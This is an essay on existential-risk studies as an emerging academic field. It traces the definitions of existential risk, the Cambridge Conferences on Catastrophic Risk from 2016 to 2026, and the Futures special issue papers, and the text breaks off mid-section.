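# The Cambridge Conferences on Catastrophic Risk and the attempt to make existential-risk studies an academic discipline

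## Existential-risk studies and what would make it a discipline

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of threats that could drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects, and of lesser global catastrophes. Its subjects include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, ecological collapse and advanced artificial intelligence. Specialists were working on several of these threats long before anyone proposed that they form one class of problem and are worth studying together. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has promoted that idea since 2016 through a series of conferences, a journal special issue and two open-access books. Researchers in the area disagree about whether existential-risk studies is an academic discipline and whether it should be one.

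### What the terms mean

Most later writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

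An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) lists three other ways humanity could lose its future. It could stagnate for ever at a low level of technology, develop technology as far as possible but end up in a hopelessly flawed state, or reach that point in good shape and later ruin itself. A world regime that permanently blocked further technical change would be a case of stagnation, even if its subjects lived in tolerable comfort. Other authors have since proposed rival definitions, but Bostrom's remains the usual reference point.

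Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. The philosopher Adrian Currie and CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, edited the special issue that followed the first conference. Their introduction, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, describes global catastrophic risks as those that could cause serious harm on a planetary scale, and treats existential risks as a particularly severe kind. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, but it may recover from other global catastrophes. Bostrom's examples of recoverable disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade.

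In practice the line is hard to draw. An all-out nuclear war would fall on one side if the survivors rebuilt and on the other if they never did, and nobody could know which for a very long time. That is a good reason to study the two kinds of risk together, as the Cambridge authors do.

Bostrom still puts great weight on the line, and explains why with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the gap between the two wars was larger than the gap between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all the generations that could have followed. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Cutting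 the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. For this calculation, Bostrom openly assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who rejects that assumption can still use the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters.

Researchers also need words for how a disaster comes about. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that began as a paper at the first Cambridge conference, brought in three terms from disaster studies. The hazard is the external source of harm, such as a new virus. A vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes them likelier to succumb, such as a public that distrusts its health authorities. Exposure is the contact between the two, which in this case might be the number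 of crowded cities the virus can reach. They join the terms in a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody can put figures into this formula, since none of its terms has a unit. It is still useful because the terms are multiplied, so lowering any one of them lowers the product. A society that cannot remove a hazard may therefore still be able to protect itself. Liu and his co-authors complain that earlier research looked mainly at hazards, and at sudden ones. A civilisation could also decline slowly through failures that look too dull to study, which the title calls "boring apocalypses". They also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by origin: some come from being human or from our place in space and time, some from inaction, some from misguided action, and some from deliberate design.

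### Why the evidence is thin

People usually learn about disasters by experiencing them. Bostrom points out that societies learned to live with epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents by trial and error, over many repetitions. That approach fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to learn from it. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that less severe global catastrophes are also very rare or without precedent, so researchers have few data. Threats from new technology also keep changing while researchers study them.

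Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that such natural events are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. The human population may have fallen to between 3,000 and 10,000 around 70,000 years ago, possibly after a supervolcanic eruption, although the timing and cause are disputed. There is no comparable record for human-made threats. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, but he conceded that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

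Even a careful calculation can mislead here, for a reason that Bostrom takes from work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. The chance of a catastrophe has two parts: the chance that it happens if the analysis is sound, and the chance that it happens if the analysis contains a serious mistake. Written out in full, with X for the catastrophe:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

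Suppose, for illustration, that physicists put the probability of a disastrous experiment at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand contains a fatal error, and that in those cases the true chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The risk from a flawed analysis is then one in ten million, a hundred times the figure the physicists reported, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. When an estimate cannot be corrected by observing what happens, other experts have to correct it, which requires a group with enough shared method to find one another's mistakes. Providing such a group is a large part of what disciplines do.

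### The organisations that took up the subject

Organised concern about human survival predates the term "existential risk". Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began the Pugwash Conferences on science and world affairs in 1957. Both efforts began with one threat, nuclear weapons. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, present them as forerunners from which a "nascent academic field" can learn.

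Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh date the interest in catastrophic risks as a class to the years after 2003, when the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century?*. The earliest research group they name is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which produced much of the founding work. Then came:

- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011)
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge (2012)
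- the Global Challenges Foundation (2012)
- the Global Survivability Institute at Kyoto University (2013)
- the Future of Life Institute (2014)
- the Freiburg Law and Governance of Existential Risk Group (2016)

By the time they wrote, courses or workshops that covered existential risk had also begun at Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard.

The Cambridge centre was therefore neither the first of its kind nor the only one. Rees founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to CSER's *About us* page, its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, the year before the first conference. The centre aimed from the beginning to build a community of researchers as well as do its own research.

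At an anniversary panel reported by CSER (2021), Tallinn explained that a community was needed because in 2011 the subject was short of money, talented researchers and academic respectability. He thought few academics would risk their careers on it without all three. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the centre's first postdocs, also remembered the lack of respectability. In her first week the press ran pieces about supermen saving the world, and she worried that outsiders would dismiss the whole enterprise as "flakey doom-mongering". Recognition as a serious academic field was meant to change that perception.

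### Topic, field and discipline

A topic is something to study, such as supervolcanoes, and a geologist can spend a lifetime on one without joining a new field. A field forms when people who work on related topics start to meet, read and respond to one another's work, and think of their problems as shared. They can still work in departments of geology or law. A discipline trains its own researchers and has jobs for them.

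Armin Krishnan's *What are Academic Disciplines?* (2009), written for Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, offers a more exact test by listing six characteristics of a discipline. The right-hand column below applies each one to existential-risk studies.

| Characteristic of a discipline | What to look for in existential-risk studies |
|---|---|
| An object of research | Catastrophic risks as a class, even if other disciplines study the single threats |
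| A body of specialist knowledge | Findings that a virologist or a climate scientist would not already have |
| Theories and concepts that organise the knowledge | Ideas that apply across threats, such as hazard, vulnerability and exposure |
| A terminology | Settled meanings for words such as "existential" and "catastrophic" |
| Research methods | Techniques suited to events without precedent, beyond those on loan from forecasting or risk analysis |
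| An institutional presence | Degrees, departments and professional associations |

Krishnan writes that the more of these characteristics a subject has, the more likely it is to be a recognised discipline, though some recognised disciplines lack several. English literature, for example, is well established despite having no unifying theory or method and no stable object. The sixth characteristic matters most because a subject needs institutions to pass from one generation of scholars to the next. New disciplines therefore tend to begin with a professorial chair at an established university.

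Sociology succeeded in becoming a discipline. Its early practitioners claimed an object of study that neighbouring subjects had left free, the organisation of contemporary society outside politics. Britain had its first chair in 1907, and departments and a profession followed. Sociologists have had trouble saying what defines their subject ever since, and British sociology declined in the 1980s after rapid growth. It remained a discipline through both, which suggests that chairs and degrees can sustain a subject despite a good deal of intellectual disorder.

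Environmental studies draws on many parent disciplines and is widely taught at universities, but on Krishnan's account it has never acquired all the hallmarks of a discipline. He groups it with women's studies and security studies, and observes that "studies" in a title usually marks a subject that dates from after the Second World War and is short of theory or methods. The name chosen at Cambridge, "Existential Risk Studies", follows this pattern. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history that divides the subject into three successive "waves" of research, Beard and Torres (2024) say that they picked the name to match Futures Studies, Science and Technology Studies and Disaster Studies. By Krishnan's rule of thumb, most fields with such names are not full disciplines.

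Being young and interdisciplinary does not in itself prevent a field from becoming a discipline. Krishnan argues that practically every discipline starts as an interdisciplinary project, led by pioneers who take the risk of leaving their old subject. To develop further, the new subject needs a different sort of researcher, willing to fill gaps and impose some order. Outside events can speed up the process. Terrorism studies was hardly a discipline before the attacks of September 2001, and grew because governments suddenly wanted what it offered. Rees told the 2021 panel that Covid had likewise helped people to see research on global risks as rigorous work.

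The object of research may be harder to define. Once vulnerabilities count as much as hazards, the subject includes weak institutions and badly drafted laws along with asteroids, and it becomes difficult to say what falls outside it. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that strict bounds may be impossible to draw, and suggest that existential risk might also serve as a framework for examining other developments. Staying interdisciplinary would not be a failure. Krishnan saw universities moving towards interdisciplinary centres and institutes, which cost less and adapt faster than departments. These centres are also easier to reorganise or close, because an established discipline can mobilise resistance when a university tries to close its department.

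Whether existential-risk studies has become a discipline therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the people who took part in the conferences came back and made the subject their main work. One-time visitors from established departments would show only that the subject attracts interest. The second is whether the literature is coherent, meaning that authors use the same terms, cite one another across different threats and build on earlier results. The third is whether the field can sustain itself, with degrees to train newcomers, posts for them to move into, and centres able to outlast their founders and first donors. On Krishnan's test, the third question matters most.

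## The Cambridge conferences from 2016 to 2026

CSER organised five conferences between 2016 and 2024 and scheduled a sixth for September 2026. It says the series aims to discuss issues that matter to existential-risk researchers and to maintain connections with the other communities whose work they draw on. These aims are slightly at odds, because a young discipline needs meetings where its own specialists can settle common problems, while regularly inviting volcanologists and lawyers suits a field that expects to keep borrowing from others. CSER changed the balance between the two aims more than once, along with the rules about who could attend and who paid.

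| Date | Place | Theme | Format and access | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 December 2016 | Clare College | Managing emerging risks | In person; call for abstracts, then registration | Templeton World Charity Foundation, Future of Life Institute, Hauser-Raspe Foundation |
| 17–18 April 2018 | Jesus College | Challenges of existential risk research | In person; about 80 people, by invitation | Templeton, Hauser-Raspe |
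| 16–19 November 2020 | Online | Rees's *Our Final Century* revisited | By invitation, with limited numbers; recordings public afterwards | Templeton |
| 19–21 April 2022 | Jesus College | Future risks, real catastrophes, global solutions | In person, with some participants online | Templeton, for the project behind the conference |
| 17–18 September 2024 | Central Cambridge | Five research themes, from systemic risk to history | In person; open call, paid tickets | Registration fees |
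| 17–18 September 2026 (as announced) | Magdalene College | Governance | In person; open call for posters, paid tickets | Fees of £120, or £60 for students; some bursaries |

### 2016: a day for each threat

The first conference spent one day each on machine intelligence, the "depreciation of earth systems" (biodiversity loss, climate change and other environmental risks) and bioengineering. According to CSER's *CCCR 2016*, speakers on each day covered what specialists understood about the risks and how to reduce them, what could be learned from earlier efforts in universities, industry and government, and what the people working on the threat should do next.

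Asking the same questions about each threat made the threats easier to compare, and work on them was at different stages. The AI day was subtitled "Creating a Community for Beneficial AI", which implies that such a community still needed building. For the bioengineering day, the organisers promised lessons from recent cases of engagement between communities, so they thought they had some experience to draw on.

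Most of the keynote speakers came from established institutions outside existential-risk research. Claire Craig of the Royal Society spoke about how policymakers manage extreme risks, and Rowan Douglas came from the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson. Peter Kareiva, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, talked about avoiding the extinction of species. On bioengineering, Zabta Shinwari of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences discussed how to teach young researchers responsible conduct, and Sam Weiss Evans of Harvard offered "words of caution" about treating things as security concerns. The AI speakers included Toby Walsh, who discussed the limits of AI, and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, who discussed the past, present and future of AI safety.

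The programme gave each of the three threats its own day. The keynotes were meant to draw lessons from across the whole range of threats, and the opening session dealt with how the different communities could combine their efforts. Without these, the conference could easily have become three separate specialist meetings.

CSER described the conference as a way to bring together what Jaan Tallinn called the "xrisk ecosystem", a thriving community with a common interest in the hazards of powerful new technologies, and to ask where its efforts should go. Cambridge Global Food Security, another interdisciplinary centre at the university, carried a different version of the announcement, in which the organisers wrote of several distinct communities, including scientists, security researchers and governance specialists, that still had much to learn from one another. The second version fits the programme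 better, as it implies only that a number of fields had overlapping interests, whereas the first implies that a field already existed.

The meeting was open to proposals from outside. PreventionWeb's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016*, a listing on a United Nations website for disaster specialists, gave 18 October as the deadline for abstracts and mid-October as the start of registration. The main funder was the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which was also funding the centre's research programme on Managing Extreme Technological Risks. The Future of Life Institute and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation also contributed. Krakovna both spoke and sat on the organising committee, so one of the sponsors helped plan the event.

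The 2016 conference produced recommendations that CSER says it used as the basis for the next one. It also supplied many of the fifteen papers in the journal issue that CSER announced in *Futures of Research in Catastrophic and Existential Risk*.

### 2018: problems common to every threat

Sixteen months later the organisers dropped the division by threat. They arranged the second conference around four difficulties in doing the research, which Catherine Rhodes of CSER introduced in a talk that the centre later released as CSER's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019). All four affect anyone who studies catastrophes, whatever the threat:

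- evaluation and impact: how to tell whether work on a catastrophe has done any good, when success means that nothing happens
- evidence: how to support claims about events that have never occurred
- scope and focus: which threats belong to the subject, and which deserve more attention than they get
- communication: how to tell officials and the public about extreme dangers without causing panic or losing their interest

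This was a step towards a shared field, because researchers who agree that these are their problems have more in common than those who discuss different threats at the same conference.

*Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018), a blog post by a visual artist who attended, describes several talks that made the four headings more concrete. Seth Baum presented a model for the probability of nuclear war, which illustrates the evidence problem because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Karin Kuhlemann addressed scope by dividing catastrophic risks into "sexy" ones, such as climate change, and "non-sexy" ones, such as overpopulation and the disappearance of insects. Andrew Maynard used the science-fiction film *Ex Machina* in a talk about creativity and imagination.

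The recordings CSER released show more of the programme. Alexandra Freeman and Kristel Fourie spoke about communication. Matthew Rendall spoke about discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones, which strongly affects the value placed on preventing a distant disaster. Tamsin Edwards asked how soon the "ice apocalypse" would come. Peter Ho discussed "black elephants", dangers that everybody can see and nobody deals with.

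Invited speakers gave talks in the mornings, and each afternoon participants chose between two workshops so that everyone could help discuss the four challenges. All three of CSER's founders attended. The artist joined the workshop on communication and told the group that a painter who is not an expert on a risk can still make people curious enough to look into it themselves. The artist's post praises the whole event, as one might expect from an invited guest. It is better evidence of the range of people CSER invited than of what the workshops achieved.

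CSER also invited experts who did not work on existential risk. Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler, who studied risk and resilience at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, came to advise on evaluation and impact. IIASA's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018) explains that CSER invited such experts because many of the four challenges also arise in other fields, and existential-risk researchers could learn from people who had already faced them.

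The same notice gives the most ambitious description of the conference's purpose. IIASA, which employed one of the participants, wrote a few days before the event that the "final goal" was to explore how to establish a new interdisciplinary sub-field that could tackle extreme technological risks systematically. CSER itself spoke more modestly of developing the community that worked on these risks. There is also some tension within IIASA's account. If other fields face the same challenges and have useful answers, the new sub-field could progress quickly by borrowing them, but it would then have few methods of its own, and methods are one of the things Krishnan looks for in a discipline.

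SJ Beard (credited at the time as Simon Beard) and Rhodes wrote the conference report, with contributions from six colleagues. They judged that the meeting had given researchers a timely chance to review their work, learn from other disciplines, concentrate on practical difficulties and identify what they were doing well. They also thought it had maintained links with communities that could contribute to the developing "science" of existential risk research. Their quotation marks around "science" suggest that they did not yet consider the field fully scientific.

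The report came out about a year and a half after the conference. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) lists it among the policy reports published between October 2019 and January 2020, alongside two other works that directly address the evidence problem. One was a review of the methods researchers had used to quantify existential threats. The review found that no single method was best, since each had merits for particular purposes, and that people in the existential-risk community often relied on figures from poor applications of a method when better ones existed.

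The other, a report aimed at the Global Challenges Foundation, was harsher. It argued that research on global catastrophic risk had made too little progress towards a unified framework of methods. It recommended focusing less on hazards alone and learning from disaster risk reduction, the established practice of making societies less vulnerable to disasters. The report blamed the slow progress partly on the political, philosophical and economic setting in which the field had grown up, and argued that a committed funder could transform it. Researchers who live on grants have an obvious interest in making that point. Their criticism of the methods is more persuasive, because they were criticising their own field.

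In 2019, a year after Rhodes introduced the conference, she and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in an editorial for the journal *Foresight* that the study of existential risk was not yet an established academic discipline. They thought the stakes justified attempts to make it one. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) quotes the editorial.

### 2020: looking back at *Our Final Century*

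CSER planned the third conference for 6 and 7 April 2020 but postponed it because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It took place online over four days in November, under the title "2020 Hindsight". Martin Rees gave the keynote. The organisers took their themes from his 2003 book *Our Final Century* and asked how research on global catastrophic risk had developed since.

CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020* lists seven sessions. The first was about what researchers could learn from the history of global catastrophic risk before 2000, and the second about assessing the chances of a catastrophe. Others covered humanity's long-term prospects, natural disasters ("threats without enemies") and the collapse of environmental systems through human activity. The remaining two, on global justice and on whether it matters who does scientific research and why, had no counterpart among the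 themes of 2016 or 2018. The question of who does research and why could apply to existential-risk researchers as well as to the scientists whose work worries them.

The speakers again came from far outside the centre's usual circle. They included Lindley Johnson of NASA, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan and Jason Hickel of Goldsmiths, University of London. Francesco Calogero represented the Pugwash tradition of scientists working against nuclear war, and Stuart Parkinson came from Scientists for Global Responsibility.

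A conference that looks back over seventeen years treats its subject as having a past worth examining, which is one sign that a field is settling down. But this one focused on a book for general readers by the host centre's co-founder. No single department owns the founding texts that sociologists argue over, whereas here the centre chose the text, the speakers and the audience.

When the conference went online, CSER kept it invitation-only and capped the numbers to protect discussion and networking, although it could have admitted almost anyone at little extra cost. It later put the talks and discussion on its website, so outsiders could watch the debate but not join it. In *Cartoons from our 2020 conference* (2020), a note presenting drawings commissioned for each session, CSER called the conference one of the few forums in the world for such issues. If that was right, an invitation mattered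 a good deal, because people without one had few other places to discuss those issues.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the conference through a new grant for a project called A Science of Global Risk. The project supplied much of the next meeting's content.

### 2022: A Science of Global Risk

A Science of Global Risk followed Managing Extreme Technological Risks and became the centre's flagship project. Its researchers wanted a systematic way to identify, manage and reduce global risks as a class. In the conference programme, CSER (2022) hypothesises that humanity cannot protect its long-term future without a science of global risk. That science has to combine rigour with imagination, include people from many backgrounds, and produce practical proposals that governments could carry out under existing policies.

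The work had three strands. Researchers developed tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them, worked with others on practical policy proposals, and tried to build a "user community", a varied, worldwide set of people who manage risk and could use the results. Specialists in climate change, volcanology and biotechnology helped test the approach. The techniques included horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new threats and opportunities), logic trees (which break a large question into smaller ones) and policy co-creation (in which researchers and officials draft proposals together).

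This project probably could not have tested its hypothesis as stated. Good forecasts and usable policy proposals would show that a science of global risk is possible and worth having, but not that humanity's safety requires one, since governments might reduce the same risks by funding climate science, public health and arms control separately. The project is better understood as an attempt to build the science and see whether anyone used it.

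The fourth conference ran for three days at Jesus College. The organisers devoted the Tuesday to future risks, the Wednesday to real catastrophes and the Thursday to global solutions. Members of the centre gave the opening talks each morning, outside speakers gave all six keynotes, and staff ran afternoon workshops on the project's methods.

CSER's *CCCR 2022* (2022) reports that on the first day Luke Kemp compared the strengths and limits of different ways of foreseeing global catastrophes and explained how researchers could combine them into a more accurate and robust system. Participants then practised in his workshop, using the results of the centre's earlier horizon scans in bioengineering, global health and research open to misuse to map future catastrophic biological risks.

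Speakers on a panel about artificial intelligence approached its risks in different ways. Jess Whittlestone discussed analysing future risks, and Shahar Avin discussed using role-play to explore extreme ones. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Cambridge's engineering department, spoke about deep learning and existential risk. Before them, Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and civil-society groups together, gave a keynote on including affected communities in AI development.

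Speakers on the second day partly addressed the shortage of evidence by turning to disasters that humanity has survived, since there is no past human extinction to study. Robin Gorna, who had worked on AIDS since the 1980s, drew lessons about communicating risk from AIDS and Covid-19. Julius Weitzdörfer spoke about the Fukushima nuclear accident, and Lalitha Sundaram about AIDS and other chronic diseases as global catastrophic risks. Chronic diseases do their damage over decades, much like the slow declines that Liu and his co-authors accused researchers of ignoring. Researchers can learn a good deal from such cases about how institutions respond under strain, but the cases are weaker evidence about events that leave no working institutions.

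Lara Mani led that day's workshop, on using scenario exercises to communicate risk. Clarissa Rios Rojas led the final day's workshop, where the task was to design a group that would connect scientists with policymakers on global catastrophic risk. CSER had hired both of them in early 2020 for A Science of Global Risk, Mani to find out which kinds of outreach work and Rios Rojas to work on policy. People in jobs created by the grant were now teaching their methods to others, as happens on a larger scale in a discipline, though this work depended on one foundation's money.

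The final day was aimed at people who might act on the research. Jenty Kirsch-Wood of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction described how her organisation was preparing for risks that spread from one system to another. Oliver Letwin, a former British politician, argued that resilience essentially means having a fallback when the main system fails.

Researchers from elsewhere contributed mostly through 24 seven-minute lightning talks, which ran alongside the first two workshops. Volcanic eruptions and food supply after a loss of sunlight were popular subjects. Others included nuclear command systems, the law on ecocide and the value of islands as refuges. Rumtin Sepasspour spoke on the policy relevance of "the Existential Risk Studies field", so at least one speaker was using that name for the subject.

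### 2024: an open call for papers

For the fifth conference, CSER invited contributions from students, researchers, practitioners and policymakers in any discipline. It also put tickets on sale, and they sold out. CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* explains that the centre opened up the conference because it had established a close network of researchers, many of whom had written for its essay collection *The Era of Global Risk*, and wanted that community to grow.

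The organisers published long descriptions of the five sessions, which together read like a list of what they thought the field had neglected.

One session was on systemic risk, where connections within a system can let a local shock cause failures elsewhere. The organisers wrote that researchers had so far done little to connect this work with the study of global catastrophes, and asked what the two could learn from each other. For another session, on emerging and understudied dangers, they conceded that people sometimes see the field as concerned with only a few hazards. They asked for papers on slow-moving disasters such as antimicrobial resistance and pollution, which many specialists already study but with little connection to work on catastrophic risk.

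The history session had a similar purpose. The organisers wrote that existential-risk researchers had long used history, but mostly "big history" covering enormous spans of time. They wanted more focused studies of particular disasters, and work on the social movements and academic fields from which the study of catastrophic risk had grown. The last two sessions were practical, one on how global catastrophes could become part of ordinary international disaster planning and the other on how intergovernmental institutions could govern such risks better.

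CSER's final programme, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), lists 25 talks, five in each session, and 30 posters. Every session had one chair from CSER and one from another organisation, such as the African Union Development Agency or the UN's disaster office. Participants could also attend workshops and a reception the day before.

The open call drew talks on a wide range of subjects. In the governance session, speakers discussed conflict in space, indigenous knowledge, whether the UN's climate panel has helped or hindered, and an outline for an international convention on existential risk. The history session covered urban disasters of the early twentieth century, African perspectives on existential risk and "liberalism after the end of the world". This range is evidence that scholars in many places thought their work belonged under the heading of existential risk.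 It is weaker evidence of a shared research programme, because speakers in a session did not have to use the same concepts or build on one another's results.

On the second afternoon the organisers held a 45-minute panel called "A Recent History of the Field". Matthew Connelly, the centre's director, took part with Rhodes and Anders Sandberg, who had spoken at the 2020 conference as an Oxford researcher and now represented the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. The title implied that the field existed and had a history, but CSER used three names for it. CSER announced the event as a way to foster "global catastrophic risk studies", used "existential and catastrophic risk studies" for the history session, and advertised its new anthology at the back of the programme as a collection from "the emerging field of Existential Risk Studies".

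### 2026: a focus on governance

CSER announced the sixth conference as a meeting of "the existential and catastrophic risk community" about the governance problems of the coming years. The University of Cambridge's booking page, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026*, listed sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and new threats to health. Participants could also attend an optional formal dinner on the first evening.

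Outsiders could propose papers for the main sessions in 2024, but this time the open call was for posters, according to *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, a notice from C2D3, another Cambridge research centre. Everyone whose poster was accepted would also get a five-minute lightning talk. The organisers wanted posters on catastrophic climate risk, AI and emerging technologies, geopolitics and nuclear weapons, and pandemic preparedness, with an open category for other topics. They expected participants to cover their own costs but offered a few need-based bursaries for tickets, travel or accommodation.

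With these themes, the organisers returned to the division by threat that they had used in 2016 and then abandoned. In 2016 they asked what specialists knew about each threat and how the people working on it could build a community, whereas for 2026 they asked how to govern each threat.

### What changed over the decade

CSER took abstracts from outside in 2016, restricted the next two conferences to invited guests, and later returned to an open call. The restriction was defensible in 2018, when the organisers wanted about eighty people to work through a set of common problems. But an invitation-only conference is weak evidence that a research community exists, because the host decides who belongs to it. The 2024 conference is better evidence, because people from many institutions submitted work and tickets sold out.

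The change in funding also suggests that the conference has become an ordinary part of university life. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the first three conferences directly and the project at the centre of the fourth. CSER credited no foundation in its announcement or programme for 2024, and it set a standard fee of £120 for 2026. The booking page includes instructions for Cambridge departments paying for their staff and students. Since departments can pay for academics to attend, the conference no longer depends entirely on a donor's interest in the subject.

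The change in purpose is less favourable to the idea of a discipline. In 2018 the organisers devoted a conference to how researchers should gather evidence, judge their impact and set the limits of their subject. In 2022 they still gave a good deal of time to methods, but treated them as tools for producing policy. None of the four main themes for 2026 is about method. Governance may well be the more urgent subject, but lawyers, political scientists and security specialists already study it, so a conference on governance gives existential-risk researchers less opportunity to work out what distinguishes their own approach.

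CSER also organised the series throughout. In an established discipline, a professional association usually runs the main conference and can move it between universities. The Cambridge series still depends on the staff and survival of a single centre.

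## The special issue and the edited volumes

CSER's staff edited three collections to give newcomers to the subject something besides talks to read, cite and argue with: a special issue of the journal *Futures* in 2018, an introductory book in 2023 and an anthology in 2024. A separate series of meetings on decision theory and AI, which CSER helped to organise, led to a fourth collection in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

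### Fifteen papers in *Futures*

Adrian Currie edited the special issue while he was a postdoc at the centre. It contains fourteen research papers and the introduction he wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. They hoped the issue would help the research community grow and show how much rigorous work people were already doing. They included contributors from several disciplines and career stages, some from outside universities.

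*Futures* had already run special issues on human extinction, in 2009, and on catastrophic threats to humanity, in 2015. It therefore offered the Cambridge group an existing readership, but it was not dedicated to the field.

Three of the fourteen papers discuss catastrophes in general. Shahar Avin and colleagues classify them by how they unfold, and Liu and his co-authors describe "boring apocalypses". Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger propose a colour-coded scale of severity and probability for use with policymakers.

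Another six each deal with a particular danger or remedy. Denkenberger and a co-author assess ways to prevent or weaken a supervolcanic eruption, many of them ambitious and untested. John Halstead asks whether research on cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere would raise or lower existential risk. He finds a plausible case on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Currie discusses a cancelled geoengineering experiment and argues that governing science well requires considering its social and political consequences. Crowley, Shang and Dando warn that advances in neuroscience could lead to new incapacitating chemical weapons faster than the treaty system can respond. Kim and Song measure how well Korean cities cope with climate change, and Kareiva and Carranza write about the collapse of ecosystems.

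The other five are about how scientists, officials and courts handle risk. Jo Husbands wants researchers to treat the possible misuse of their work as an ordinary professional responsibility, as they treat plagiarism. Claire Craig observes that politicians fear failing to act when they should have, whereas scientists fear reporting a result that does not hold up. Binder studies criminal prosecutions after disasters, and Aicardi and colleagues describe how the Human Brain Project, a large neuroscience programme, tried to anticipate ethical problems. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan compared how different countries represent future generations in government. They recommended a cross-party group on the subject in the British Parliament, and launched one themselves in January 2018.

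Ecologists, lawyers and urban planners evidently had something to offer, but it is harder to tell from a list of topics whether they were contributing to the same body of knowledge. Three of the papers show how differently the contributors approached the subject.

### Classifying catastrophes by how they unfold

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) wanted to get beyond lists of possible disasters, so in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* they ask of each scenario which critical system breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. They call a system critical if disturbing it beyond a certain point could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the food supply and the cells of the human body.

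They illustrate the method with an asteroid. If people lack the technology to deflect it, the impact throws up dust, which the atmosphere carries around the world. The dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply. A supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war could darken the sky similarly. Someone who plans for these disasters one at a time may therefore undervalue a measure that would help in all three, such as producing food without sunlight.

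"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" places eight scenarios, from a natural pandemic to weaponised AI, in a grid of the critical systems they could damage and the ways the harm could spread. It can spread through things that copy themselves, such as germs, computer worms and ideas. It can also travel through air and water, or through human transport and communications.

The grid leaves out failures of prevention because there are too many possible combinations. One pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory accidentally released a germ. The two could spread in the same way but require different policies.

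They expected the full classification to help governments find measures that work against several threats and identify which experts to consult in a crisis. It could also draw attention to combinations nobody had studied. They accepted that a measure covering several threats does not automatically deserve priority, since that also depends on cost, effectiveness and the probability of each threat, none of which appears in the grid. They credited the idea of alternative foods, their best example, to a 2015 book by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce.

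The classification is more useful for organising what specialists already know than for prediction. A new field also needs to organise its knowledge, and Krishnan counts organising concepts among the marks of a discipline. All six authors worked at CSER, and according to a note to the 2024 reprint, Avin and colleagues provided a framework for much of the centre's research.

### Catastrophes without a spectacular cause

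Liu and colleagues, then at the University of Copenhagen, used legal ideas of blame to sort humanity's weaknesses. Some result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Others are closer to negligence. Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, for example, so a single engineered disease could do enormous damage.

People also create some weaknesses on purpose. A nuclear power may plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, although the sensors can be wrong. It accepts a higher risk of accidental war in return for a more convincing deterrent. Populations can choose exposure to danger as well. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans in a place it knew to be unsafe, because people wanted to live there for reasons other than survival.

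The most original step in the paper is a change to the formula that multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Researchers had usually assumed that the hazard must be enormous:

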